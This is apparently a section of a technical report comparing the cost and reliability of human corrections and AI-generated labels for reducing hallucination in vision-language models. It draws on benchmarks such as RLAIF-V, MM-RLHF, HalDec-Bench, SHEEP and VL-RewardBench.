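**Cost per point of hallucination removed.** On MHumanEval, the share of answers with any hallucination fell by 19.2 percentage points with the *RLHF-V* recipe and by 22.6 with the *RLAIF-V* recipe for LLaVA 1.5. Dividing each recipe's first-model total cost by its reduction gives $262 per point for *RLHF-V* and $143 for *RLAIF-V*. This gap is much smaller than the gap in cost per label because *RLAIF-V* used more than eleven times as many prompts.

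Tuning on VQAv2 accounted for about half of the improvement in *RLHF-V*. Dividing the cost of the corrections by only the other 9.6 points gives $524 per point, twice the figure for the whole improvement.

Cost per point also depends on how much the model hallucinated to begin with. On Object HalBench, Yu and colleagues lowered LLaVA 1.5's response-level hallucination rate by 44.0 points, at $20 per point for data collection and training. OmniLMM started at a much lower rate and improved by only 14.9 points, at $62 per point. Current models invent few objects, so removing another point would probably cost even more. A fair comparison of human and AI labels would therefore have to start from the same model.

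**Cost per new model.** If $M$ is the number of models, the total cost in dollars is

$$C_{\text{human}} = 2{,}400 + 2{,}629M, \qquad C_{\text{AI}} = 2{,}027 + 1{,}214M$$

The $10,000 pays for two models with human corrections or six with AI feedback. For a developer who regularly releases new models, the number of models the budget covers matters more than the price of a label.

A new model often needs new human corrections, since models make different mistakes. Yan and colleagues warn that their annotations are specific to one version of LLaVA and that a model with different errors may need new ones. Yu and colleagues argue that correcting every model's answers by hand is too expensive.

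Labels can sometimes serve more than one model. In *RLAIF-V*, pairs made from OmniLMM's answers also reduced hallucination in four other models. Reusing AI-made pairs would cut the cost of a further model from $1,214 to about $96 for training, plus any new validation.

A reward model is another way to reuse human labels. Gunjal and colleagues trained one on InstructBLIP's errors and also used it to choose among LLaVA's answers, which raised the truthful share of LLaVA's content from 80.5% to 83.4%. This saved annotation but required more computing each time the model was used, because LLaVA had to generate 16 answers for each one kept.

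### How the result depends on the assumptions

Pay matters most. If annotators and validators both earn more, the cost of each further model changes as follows:

| Hourly pay | Human corrections | AI feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2,629 | $1,214 | 2.2 |
| $25 | $6,549 | $1,739 | 3.8 |
| $50 | $13,083 | $2,614 | 5.0 |

The higher rates are hypothetical, but work such as checking medical images requires specialists, who cost far more than $10 an hour. AI feedback would also cost more, because specialists would have to validate it. At $50 an hour, validation would cost twice as much as all the computing.

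At the original $10 an hour, human corrections would be cheaper than AI feedback for each further model only if a correction took less than about 3.2 minutes or a GPU-hour cost more than about $5.30. Using a proprietary labeler could also make human corrections the cheaper option. In the earlier example, checking one claim per call cost $3,904 for 16,000 prompts, more than the $2,629 total for a further model with human corrections. Sending all the claims in an answer in one call would reduce the fees to $576, and AI feedback would probably still be cheaper after adding the cost of the computing needed to write the answers.

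The budget compares two complete recipes, so it doesn't show the cheapest way to use either kind of label. A developer might need fewer than 16,000 AI-labeled prompts, or might combine a small number of corrections with many AI labels and save on both.

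## Tests of how often AI labels agree with human judgment

The worked budget included paying a person to check 300 of the AI-made pairs for each model, but it didn't estimate how many would be wrong. Two projects have measured how often AI labels agree with human judgment. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues found that people agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs made with an open labeler. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the human ranking for only 74% of pairs. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how hard the comparisons were.

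### The audit of the RLAIF-V pairs

Yu and colleagues had people check pairs from four sources and trained LLaVA 1.5 separately on the pairs from each source. The last column gives the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench after training.

| Source of the pairs | Human agreement | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim checking, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim-by-claim checking, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0% |
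| One overall score per answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V's scores in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Among the open labelers, the more often people agreed with a labeler, the less the model trained on its labels tended to hallucinate. VLFeedback did not fit this pattern. People agreed with its pairs slightly more often than with OmniLMM's, yet the model trained on VLFeedback hallucinated more, perhaps because most of the answers came from other models.

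The paper does not state how many pairs people checked. The figures 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7% match 29, 27 and 20 out of 30, so each sample may have been only 30 pairs. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the best result is 83% to 99%, and the two claim-by-claim labelers differ by only two pairs. The better of them is nine pairs ahead of overall scoring, a gap that would be hard to attribute to chance.

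The audit also counted ties as agreement. If a person thought that two answers were equally accurate, the pair passed no matter which one the labeler had preferred. Let $t$ be the share of ties and $a$ the labeler's accuracy on the other pairs:

$$\text{agreement} = t + (1-t)\,a$$

If a third of the pairs were ties and counted as agreement, a labeler with 96.7% agreement would be 95% accurate on the rest, while one with 66.7% agreement would be 50% accurate, no better than chance. Counting ties this way therefore raises a poor labeler's score much more than a good one's.

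Agreement with human judgment also depends on how the verdicts are combined. When Yu and colleagues ranked answers by the percentage of rejected claims instead of the number, agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3%. The model trained on these rankings hallucinated objects in 27.1% of its descriptions instead of 13.3%, and its MHumanEval rate was 53.4% instead of 41.8%. A percentage lets correct claims offset false ones, so an answer with two errors in ten claims ranks above an answer with one error in four.

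In a separate check, annotators reviewed 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on each of two tests. GPT-4 was given only text, so it relied on what people had written about each image. The annotators accepted 85 verdicts on MMHal-Bench, which provides a few object labels for each image, and 96 on the team's own test, which provides descriptions averaging 706 words. Better information about the image probably explains much of the difference. Both figures may be somewhat high, since people asked whether they agree with a verdict may accept one they would not have reached themselves.

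### GPT-4o and the human rankings in MM-RLHF

Zhang and colleagues drew about ten questions from each category of their dataset, which gave 170 pairs of answers, and treated the human rankings as correct. They tested GPT-4o and their own 7-billion-parameter reward model, which writes a critique of each answer before scoring it. They also replaced the reward model's critiques with the annotators' written comments.

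| Type of question | GPT-4o | Reward model | Reward model with human critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer about an image | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Short answer about an image | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| Video | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Safety | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| **All pairs** | **74%** | **85%** | **93%** |

A stricter measure is the share of questions for which every pair was in the right order. GPT-4o scored 50% on this measure, while the reward model scored 67% with its own critiques and 87% with human ones. With human critiques, the reward model also scored roughly 90% on the less strict measure.

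This suggests that the reward model mainly had trouble detecting errors in answers. Once a critique identified the error, the model could usually give the right score. But the critiques came from the same annotation as the answer key. A comment that an answer miscounts the cups nearly reveals the ranking, so 93% is not an independent measure of accuracy. The critiques also barely helped with safety questions.

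Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the best models of the time were far worse than human experts at comparing answers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the humans' own rankings served as the answer key, so humans scored 100% by definition. A second annotator would presumably have disagreed with some of those rankings too. The reward model also had an advantage over GPT-4o because it was trained on annotations from the same project.

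### Why both results can hold

The pairs in *RLAIF-V* were probably easier to judge than those in *MM-RLHF*, since the *RLAIF-V* method drops any pair whose answers have equal numbers of rejected claims. The answers in *MM-RLHF* came mostly from strong models, and the test included answers people had ranked next to each other. The *MM-RLHF* annotators also weighed helpfulness and ethics, so GPT-4o could judge every visual detail correctly and still disagree with them.

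A calculation shows how much the closeness of two answers matters. Suppose a labeler judges each claim correctly 85% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and pairs with equal numbers of rejected claims are dropped.

| Answers compared | Share of remaining pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Kitchen answers: 3 errors in 4 claims, 1 error in 3 | 98% |
| 1 error in 4 claims, none in 4 | 85% |
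| 1 error in 20 claims, none in 20 | About 64% |

The same labeler can therefore look excellent or poor. The first row also shows that a figure like 96.7% for pairs does not mean 96.7% of verdicts on single claims are right. Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic, though, because a labeler may repeat the same mistake.

GPT-4o's results by category fit this explanation. It scored 95% on long answers about images, the category closest to the *RLAIF-V* descriptions, which is nearly the same as the 96.7% in the audit. Short answers and multiple-choice questions lowered its average. Some questions in the dataset were also defective. One geometry problem didn't give enough information to find the length of a side. The human annotator noted that the problem had no solution, but GPT-4o gave the top rank to an answer that calculated a length.

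### Scores on reward benchmarks

Larger tests confirm that accuracy depends on the kind of answers compared. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs of answers and asked models to pick the better one in each pair. The table gives some of these models' accuracy on all pairs, on pairs of long answers where people had judged one correct and the other incorrect, and on pairs of short answers to visual questions.

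| Judge | All pairs | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0% | 63.5% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 62.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 62.4% | 60.0% | 77.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.9% | 53.3% | 51.8% |

GPT-4o did much better on short answers than on long ones here, the reverse of its results in *MM-RLHF*, so length is probably not what makes a comparison hard. For the short questions, Yasunaga and colleagues paired the known right answer with a generated wrong one, which can be easy to rule out. Most of the long answers came from strong models and could differ in one detail. In one pair, the answers differed on whether a road sign allowed traffic in two directions or three.

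Models that judge whole answers poorly may still give useful verdicts on single claims. LLaVA-1.5-13B performed at about chance level when judging whole answers. But when Yu and colleagues had the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B check single claims from its own answers, training it on those labels lowered its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from about 54% to 39.5%. Training it on its overall scores instead lowered the rate to 48.4%.

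VL-RewardBench is more directly relevant because it has a separate section on hallucination, alongside sections on general instructions and reasoning, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). For the hallucination section, Zhang and colleagues list scores of 72.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 67.6% for GPT-4o, 55.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32.8% for the open Qwen2-VL-72B. Their own reward model scored only 50.5%, after scoring 85% on pairs from its own dataset. A labeler's accuracy on one set of pairs is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on another, so a developer would need to check it on the training pairs.

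These general-purpose judges all date from 2023 or 2024, and current models would probably score higher. Newer benchmarks may also depend less on people. *Sailing by the Stars* describes VLRMBench, whose test data came from AI annotations that people then verified, and SVIP, which labels each reasoning step automatically. If the labeler makes a mistake that is also in the answer key, such a test counts it as agreement.

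### How reliable the human labels are

People also disagree with each other. For the long answers in *Multimodal RewardBench*, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct, and the majority decided. In early trials, all three agreed on 61% of the answers. This share rose to 75% after Yasunaga and colleagues told them to look for major errors and omissions and to ignore ambiguous points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

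If each annotator is right with probability $a$ and their mistakes are independent, all three agree with probability $a^3 + (1-a)^3$. An agreement rate of 75% then implies that each annotator is right about 91% of the time and the majority about 98%. Under the earlier instructions, the figures were 85% and 94%. Each pair depends on two majority decisions, so about 5% of the pairs might contain a wrong one. That is far too few to explain why the best judges scored only about 63% on these pairs. The real error rate could be higher, because three people can all overlook the same small object. The clearer instructions also made the labels less useful for studying hallucination, since an answer with a minor invented detail could now pass as correct.

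Raw agreement can make labelers look more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two annotators each judge the same 100 claims:

| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: supported** | 85 | 5 |
| **First annotator: hallucinated** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 claims. But each of them calls 90% of the claims supported, so even if they labeled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard chance-corrected measure, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

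$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators in the example agree on only 5 of the 15 claims that at least one of them called a hallucination. A labeler that never called a claim a hallucination would agree with either annotator 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

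The 75% in *Multimodal RewardBench* is the rate at which all three annotators agreed, not corrected for chance. When three yes-or-no judgments are not unanimous, one of the three pairs of annotators still agrees, so the average agreement between two annotators was 0.75 + 0.25/3, or 83%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.67 if the annotators called half of the answers correct, but 0.48 if they called 80% correct. For a choice between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so GPT-4o's 74% in *MM-RLHF* corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

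Errors in human labels can also distort tests of hallucination. POPE, a widely used test, asks whether a given object is in a photograph and takes its correct answers from COCO's human labels. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked these labels and found many more errors among the "yes" answers than among the "no" answers. With the corrected labels, every model had fewer correct "yes" answers. On questions about randomly chosen objects, false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models. Models had received credit under the old labels for naming objects that were not there, and the corrections substantially changed the models' ranking. Object HalBench also relies on COCO labels, so its hallucination rates may contain similar errors.

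COCO annotators were supposed to label a few members of a crowd individually and mark the rest as a group. *TIDE* (2020), which examined the mistakes of object detectors, found that annotators very often forgot to mark the group, or drew its area without labeling it as a group. A surprising number of the detectors' most confident apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. Others were matters of interpretation, such as whether an action figure counts as a person or a reflection counts as an object.

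Fatigue probably contributes to such mistakes. Yan and colleagues limited it in *ViGoR* by using simpler photographs. This probably made their labels more accurate, but it also makes them weak evidence of how reliable people are on busy street scenes or dense charts.

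## Which hallucinations people catch and AI labelers miss

Yu and colleagues report that 41.2% of the segments people corrected for *RLHF-V* concerned objects and 16.5% concerned numbers. These shares depend heavily on which mistakes the models made, and they don't show which of those mistakes an AI labeler would have missed.

The errors people correct most often can differ a lot from the errors an AI labeler misses most often. Suppose an AI labeler overlooked 10% of object errors and 50% of number errors. For every 100 segments that people corrected, it would miss about four object errors and eight number errors, even though object errors are two and a half times as common. Measuring the actual miss rates requires people and models to label the same answers.

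Tests of this kind suggest that AI labelers are weakest on wrong counts, objects described as facing the wrong way, and errors the labeler would make itself. They are probably also weak on misread text, though the evidence is thinner. Exact detection rates for each type are scarce. According to *HalluScope* (2026), most detection methods focus on locating errors and distinguish few types. One of them, MHALO, trains a model to mark the wrong words but predicts only coarse categories.

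### Sentences that both people and models judged

In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had people check about 104,000 sentences, most of them from image descriptions by various models. Crowdworkers labeled each sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge, and qualified reviewers then checked the labels. About 16,800 sentences were incorrect. The annotators also recorded the type of each error and the words that contained it.

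Vision-language models then judged the same sentences one at a time, scoring how well each matched its image from 0 to 100. The next table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would give 50%. ShareGPT4V is an open captioning model from 2023.

| Judge | ShareGPT4V's sentences | GPT-4o's sentences | GPT-5's sentences | Gemini-3-Pro's sentences |
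|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 59.4% | 56.7% | 50.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama-4 400B | 81.1% | 71.9% | 65.1% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 54.2% |

Saito and colleagues compared the scores that judges gave to each type of error and found that judges were worst at catching errors in direction and number. They tended to give sentences with these errors high scores, as if the sentences were correct. A direction error misstates which way an object faces, such as saying a car faces right when it faces left. The judges' trouble with numbers fits the poor counting that Yin and colleagues found in *FREAK*.

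Attribute errors, such as a wrong color or texture, were the most common for many of the models that wrote the descriptions. In *RLHF-V*, object errors were by far the most common. The two projects categorized errors differently, but the change is consistent with other evidence that newer models invent fewer objects.

The errors of stronger models are harder to detect. GPT-5 had an error in only 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.6% for ShareGPT4V, and the remaining errors were often small details. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the sentences a labeler flags are actually correct. An AUROC of 76% roughly allows a labeler to catch 70% of incorrect sentences while wrongly flagging 30% of correct ones. Among 1,000 sentences by GPT-5, such a labeler would flag about 46 of the 65 incorrect ones and 280 correct ones, so only 14% of its flags would be right. A stricter threshold would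 reduce the false alarms but miss more errors.

Judges did especially poorly on their own mistakes. Gemini-3-Pro did better than GPT-5 on sentences from six of the eight models that wrote descriptions in the main comparison, but on its own sentences it scored 54.2% to GPT-5's 60.4%. Every judge had trouble with Gemini-3-Pro's sentences, so the difficulty of the errors explains part of its low score, but not why it fell behind GPT-5. GPT-4o also gave its own incorrect sentences higher scores than it gave Llama-4's incorrect ones. This matters for methods in which a model labels its own answers, as OmniLMM did in *RLAIF-V*.

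Averaging two judges' scores usually helped. Llama-4 109B and GPT-5-mini together scored 86.0% on ShareGPT4V's sentences, 4.5 points above the better judge alone. The gain was only 1.7 points, to 57.9%, on Gemini-3-Pro's sentences, because both judges missed the same subtle errors.

Locating the wrong words is harder than detecting that a sentence is faulty. Saito and colleagues gave four models sentences with known errors, told them that an error was present and asked them to locate it. The best, Llama-4 400B, located only 24.2% of the segments that people had marked. The test did not include GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro. Still, a labeler has to locate an error before correcting it, so a good score for detecting faulty sentences doesn't guarantee good corrections.

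### A test with planted errors

SHEEP, an August 2026 benchmark by Mickus and colleagues, has 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five vision-language models produced 18,400 of them. The other 1,600 contain errors that people added deliberately. Writers composed 400 of these, and the team machine-translated each into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand.

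Three annotators marked the spans of each answer that were wrong and sorted them into inventions, mischaracterizations, misread text, miscounts and other errors. A mischaracterization describes something in the image incorrectly, so the category includes most attribute, action and position errors.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model, received nearly the same instructions as the annotators, but it gave each answer as a whole a single label, which could also be "no hallucination". Mickus and colleagues counted its label as correct if at least one of the three annotators had used it. Precision is the share of Gemma's labels that were correct, and recall is the share of the annotators' labels that Gemma also gave. Both appear to be averaged across labels.

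| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with planted errors | 66.4% | 57.6% | 50.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 57.4% | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 54.3% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
| InternVL3 | 53.2% | 46.0% | 38.3% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 48.5% | 49.2% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.9% | 50.3% | 41.2% |

These scores are low for such a lenient rule. Some disagreements are harmless for preference training, because the judge often confused inventions with mischaracterizations. If an answer describes a taxi as a bus and the judge labels this an invention, it has still found the error. More seriously, the judge labeled many answers as free of hallucinations when annotators had found one. It also rated its own answers as less likely to contain hallucinations than those of the other models.

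As the judge, Gemma 3 flagged misread text and miscounts much less often than inventions and mischaracterizations. These errors may have been rarer, but to collect enough of them, Mickus and colleagues had to include every answer the judge had placed in either category, while human writers could produce them on request. If a developer uses such a judge to choose which answers people check, those people will probably see few reading and counting errors.

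A second detector, adapted from HalluShift++, made the opposite kind of mistake by flagging many correct tokens. It looks for signs of hallucination, such as uncertainty and unusual attention patterns, inside LLaVA-NeXT as the model processes an answer. On randomly chosen answers, it found 67.2% of the hallucinated tokens, but only 18.0% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated. On the planted errors, it found 84.6%, and 26.3% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated. Training on its labels would penalize several correct tokens for every hallucinated one.

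### Seeing and reasoning

In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) conclude that model judges fail mainly at seeing, and less at reasoning. The benchmark has 1,250 pairs of answers, and the judge has to pick the better one. People checked all the labels and recorded what was wrong with the worse answer in 895 pairs:

- 531 had an existence error, meaning that the answer was wrong about whether something was in the image.
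- 184 had a recognition error, which covers text, positions, scenes and faces.
- 69 had an attribute error.
- 60 had a counting error.
- 51 had some other error.

GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer in 67.9% of the existence pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong in 80.9% of the recognition pairs and 74.1% of the counting pairs. The much larger Qwen2-VL-72B was still wrong in 55.9% of the counting pairs. The average error rate on reasoning problems was 41.8%.

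Most of these rates are worse than guessing because of how Li and colleagues chose the pairs. They had four small models judge a large pool of general and hallucination pairs and kept only those that all four got wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four, so its high error rates are almost guaranteed. The reasoning pairs did not go through this filter, so comparing the rates can't show whether seeing or reasoning is the greater weakness. Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time on randomly chosen pairs.

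GPT-4o wasn't used to choose the pairs, yet it got 32% of the hallucination pairs wrong, far more than one would expect from a strong judge on ordinary pairs. Different models evidently tend to fail on the same images. Taking a majority vote over seven judgments instead of one raised GPT-4o's average accuracy only from 60.3% to 62.7%, and going from one judgment to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's by 1.7 points. This is consistent with systematic label errors, which mostly recur when a model repeats the judgment.

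There is better evidence that perception limits model judges. Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B outperform Llama-4 on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images from many academic subjects, but Llama-4 was better at finding errors in Saito and colleagues' descriptions. In *MM-RLHF*, a reward model usually ranked answers correctly once it had a human critique that named the error. In both cases, noticing the error seems to have been harder than judging its importance.

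### Why AI labelers miss errors

An object detector can confirm that a thing is present, but it does not usually check attributes or relations. In kitchen answer A, it would reject the toaster and accept the cups and the sink. It would miss the wrong position, and it would also miss the wrong number unless someone had set it up to count.

Li and colleagues, a different team, found in their 2026 multi-turn evaluation that object-based rates were nearly useless for estimating how many hallucinations people had marked. A broader score, which compared answers with a list of each image's objects, attributes and relations, did somewhat better, correlating with the human counts at 0.22 to 0.33 for all four models tested. A grader based on GPT-4 ranged from −0.02 to 0.33, so even the best of these methods misses many of the hallucinations people mark.

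**A yes-or-no check is only as good as the labeler's perception.** If a labeler can't tell two cups from three, asking "Are there three cups?" doesn't help. *RLAIF-V* reports that GPT-4V "always misunderstands the existence and number of objects". It gives no error rate, and "always" is surely an exaggeration, but the problem was serious enough that the paper's benchmark used GPT-4 to judge answers instead, working only from human-corrected written descriptions of the images. The human evaluation in *RLHF-V* found object errors in 22.6% of GPT-4V's answers, position errors in 12.3% and number errors in 11.0%.

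The open labelers had weaknesses too. On MMHal-Bench, which rates answers from 0 to 6, OmniLMM averaged 4.92 on questions about attributes and 2.42 on counting. The gap is large, though each average covers only 12 questions. When such a model labels its own answers, its labels are probably more reliable for colors than for numbers.

**Labelers and trained models assign high probability to the same errors.** Saito and colleagues paired sentences with randomly chosen images, so that the image had little influence, and found that Llama-4 assigned higher probabilities to hallucinated sentences than to correct ones. For example, a toaster is plausible in a description of a kitchen, so a labeler that relies partly on plausibility will tend to accept an invented one.

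A labeler's accuracy on random questions can overstate how well it catches the trained model's hallucinations. Suppose the labeler wrongly accepts an absent object in 10% of all images, but in 60% of the images where the trained model invents that object, because the same features mislead both models. The labeler would score 90% on random questions about absent objects but catch only 40% of the invented objects that training is meant to remove.

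Something similar may explain why GPT-4o and Llama-4 gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a description, whether or not they were correct. The judges saw each sentence alone, without its position, but opening sentences tend to be general summaries, and Llama-4 assigned these higher probabilities. The judges may therefore miss an error in a sentence such as "This is a kitchen with three cups."

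**Checking an answer claim by claim misses some errors.** Suppose the answer about the kitchen with two cups is "Two cups stand to the left of the sink. The third cup is blue." Each claim becomes a separate question. The labeler accepts the first claim, but the second becomes "Is the third cup blue?", which assumes there is a third cup. If one of the real cups is blue, the labeler may answer yes. A person who reads both sentences together can easily see the contradiction. *RLAIF-V* also removes subjective statements before checking, so it would not test a claim that the people in a photograph look angry.

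An AI labeler that only checks the claims in an answer will miss omissions, such as a sink in the image that the answer never mentions. A person who compares the answer with the whole image can notice what is missing.

### Results by task after training on AI labels

If a labeler can't detect a type of error, training on its labels should do little to reduce that error. Yu and colleagues tested this indirectly in *RLAIF-V*, with 261 questions sorted by the main skill each one requires. For each question, GPT-4 judged whether the trained model's answer or GPT-4V's had fewer hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, apparently with ties counted as half a win.

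| Skill | Questions | LLaVA 1.5, before and after | OmniLMM, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving details | 61 | 50.0 → 59.8 | 54.1 → 65.6 |
| Perceiving the overall scene | 50 | 31.0 → 46.0 | 56.0 → 55.0 |
| Reasoning about relations | 38 | 36.8 → 39.5 | 35.5 → 56.6 |
| Creative writing | 33 | 22.7 → 39.4 | 43.9 → 54.0 |
| Reasoning about attributes | 32 | 42.2 → 35.9 | 48.4 → 55.7 |
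| Reading text | 28 | 33.9 → 37.5 | 33.9 → 32.1 |
| Predicting events over time | 11 | 40.9 → 36.4 | 36.4 → 63.6 |
| Logic, code and mathematics | 8 | 12.5 → 31.3 | 6.3 → 29.2 |

Reading text is the only skill that hardly changed in either model. On 28 questions, one model's score changed by the equivalent of one question and the other's by half a question. On a separate set of 99 questions, 11 of which involved reading text, both models improved by about one question or less. Both models gained around ten points in perceiving details on the larger set.

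Labelers that read poorly could produce this result, but so could a model that can't make out the letters in an image, because it can't learn to read them from a few thousand preference pairs, however good the labels are. The last two rows have too few questions to support any conclusion. LLaVA's decline in predicting events, for instance, amounts to half a question.

### Errors that people miss

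A benchmark labeled by people can't show which errors only a model detects. If a model judge flags a real mistake that every annotator overlooked, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. Some of the flags counted as false alarms for Gemma 3 in SHEEP may have been correct.

Planted errors are a better way to test people. The writers for SHEEP knew which mistake they had put in each answer and were told to make it discoverable from the image alone. Annotators still left some of these answers unmarked. Two annotators agreed about 79% of the time on whether a planted-error answer contained a hallucination, and about 71% of the time for randomly chosen model answers. (These figures follow from the reported agreement scores of 0.57 and 0.41, on a scale where chance is 0.) Mickus and colleagues think much of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination, so not every unmarked error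 is an oversight.

People also disagree about which words are wrong. In one French example, a model that was asked what a black sheep was doing answered that it was grazing. All three annotators marked a hallucination, but one marked four short spans, another two longer ones, and the third the entire answer. If they had been writing corrections for training, they would have produced three different preference pairs.

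Models can help find bad labels. To build *VL-RewardBench*, Li and colleagues started with 3,785 pairs for which all four small models disagreed with the existing label. Human reviewers kept only 932 of them (25%). They discarded pairs in which the answer labeled better was actually worse, both answers were wrong, the answers differed only in style, or the image was too poor to judge. The original labels came partly from people and partly from models, and the published counts don't separate the reasons for discarding pairs. Even so, a person should probably recheck a label when several models disagree with it.

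An AI labeler may be good enough to select text with few errors but not to find most of the mistakes. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences that Llama-4 109B scored highest, just 5.0% of the GPT-4o sentences they kept contained an error. Overall, though, Llama-4 was mediocre at telling GPT-4o's correct sentences from its incorrect ones.

On specialist images, an ordinary annotator may be no better than the model at catching hallucinations. A crowdworker can't reliably tell whether a report misdescribes a chest X-ray, for example. Li and colleagues removed questions that required more than graduate-level knowledge, and the other tests used mostly everyday scenes, so the detection rates from all these tests aren't a sound basis for estimating how well a model or an untrained person would check medical reports. Measuring that would require radiologists to label the same reports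 as the model.

### What newer models have improved

Current judges are fairly good at finding the simpler errors of older models. FOIL, a test from 2017, changes a single word in a correct caption, and GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 94.6% on it. GPT-5-mini scored 85.4% on M-HalDetect, Gunjal and colleagues' 2023 dataset of errors by InstructBLIP. But it scored only 69.7% on sentences written by GPT-4o, so a good result on an older benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will label a newer model's answers well.

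AI judges have also clearly improved. On ShareGPT4V's sentences, the AUROC rose from 59.4% for LLaVA-NeXT 72B to 75.8% for GPT-4o and about 85% for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. Even advanced judges in that test were still weak at counting and direction, but the strongest of them date from 2025, and newer models may well have narrowed those gaps. *RLAIF-V* used a smaller LLaVA-NeXT as its labeler, so developers who repeat that experiment today can use a much better one.

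## Comparisons of human and AI labels on the same prompts

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training LLaVA 1.5 7B on human corrections and, separately, on AI-labeled answers to the same prompts. The AI labels reduced hallucination far more, even though people catch errors that AI labelers miss. But the answers in the two datasets came from different models, which probably matters more here than who judged them.

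### The experiment on the RLHF-V prompts

The experiment used three sets of preference pairs. The AI labeler was LLaVA-NeXT 34B, which checked answers claim by claim. All results are percentages.

| Training pairs | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench, response-level | Object HalBench, mention-level | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 54.5 | 27.8 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
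| Human corrections | Another model's answer, corrected by a person | The same answer, uncorrected | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| AI-labeled | LLaVA 1.5's own answer | LLaVA 1.5's own answer | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| Mixed | Another model's answer, corrected by a person | LLaVA 1.5's own answer | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 | 83.0 |

On 300 photographs, the gap between 28.5% and 10.1% is about 55 descriptions, far too many to be due to chance. The gap is smaller on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, where human corrections raised F1 by 6.9 points and AI labels raised it by 8.4.

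The mixed pairs differ from the AI-labeled pairs only in the preferred answer, yet this change raised the response-level hallucination rate from 10.1% to 25.7%. That is 15.6 of the 18.4 points separating the AI labels from the human corrections. A person had corrected every preferred answer in the mixed set, so these answers were probably more accurate than the ones they replaced, as Yu and colleagues also assume. Poor human judgment therefore can't explain the worse result.

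They attribute this to shallow patterns introduced by the human-corrected text. For example, if LLaVA 1.5 usually begins with "The image features" and the corrected answers usually don't, training on the mixed pairs can lower the loss by making that phrase less likely, whether or not the answer mentions an object that isn't in the image. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem with pairs made by inserting errors into answers. Reward models trained on such pairs tend to learn what distinguishes edited text from original text.

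The AMBER results for the mixed pairs fit this explanation. Accuracy was slightly lower than before training, but F1 was 5.3 points higher. When accuracy stays the same, F1 can rise only if the model more often gives the answer that F1 counts as positive. The mixed pairs seem to have changed LLaVA 1.5's tendency to answer yes or no without improving its ability to tell which answer is right.

### Corrections of other models' answers

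The result with ordinary human corrections is more likely due to a mismatch between models than to shallow patterns, since both answers in those pairs share most of their wording. LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote none of the answers that people corrected, and training it to avoid another model's mistakes helps only if it makes the same ones. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the corrected answers, LLaVA 1.0 28.8%, Zephyr_MM 14.6%, InstructBLIP 13.1% and Qwen-VL-Chat 4.9%. The released dataset is evidently broader than the one in the *RLHF-V* paper, for which people corrected answers by Muffin.

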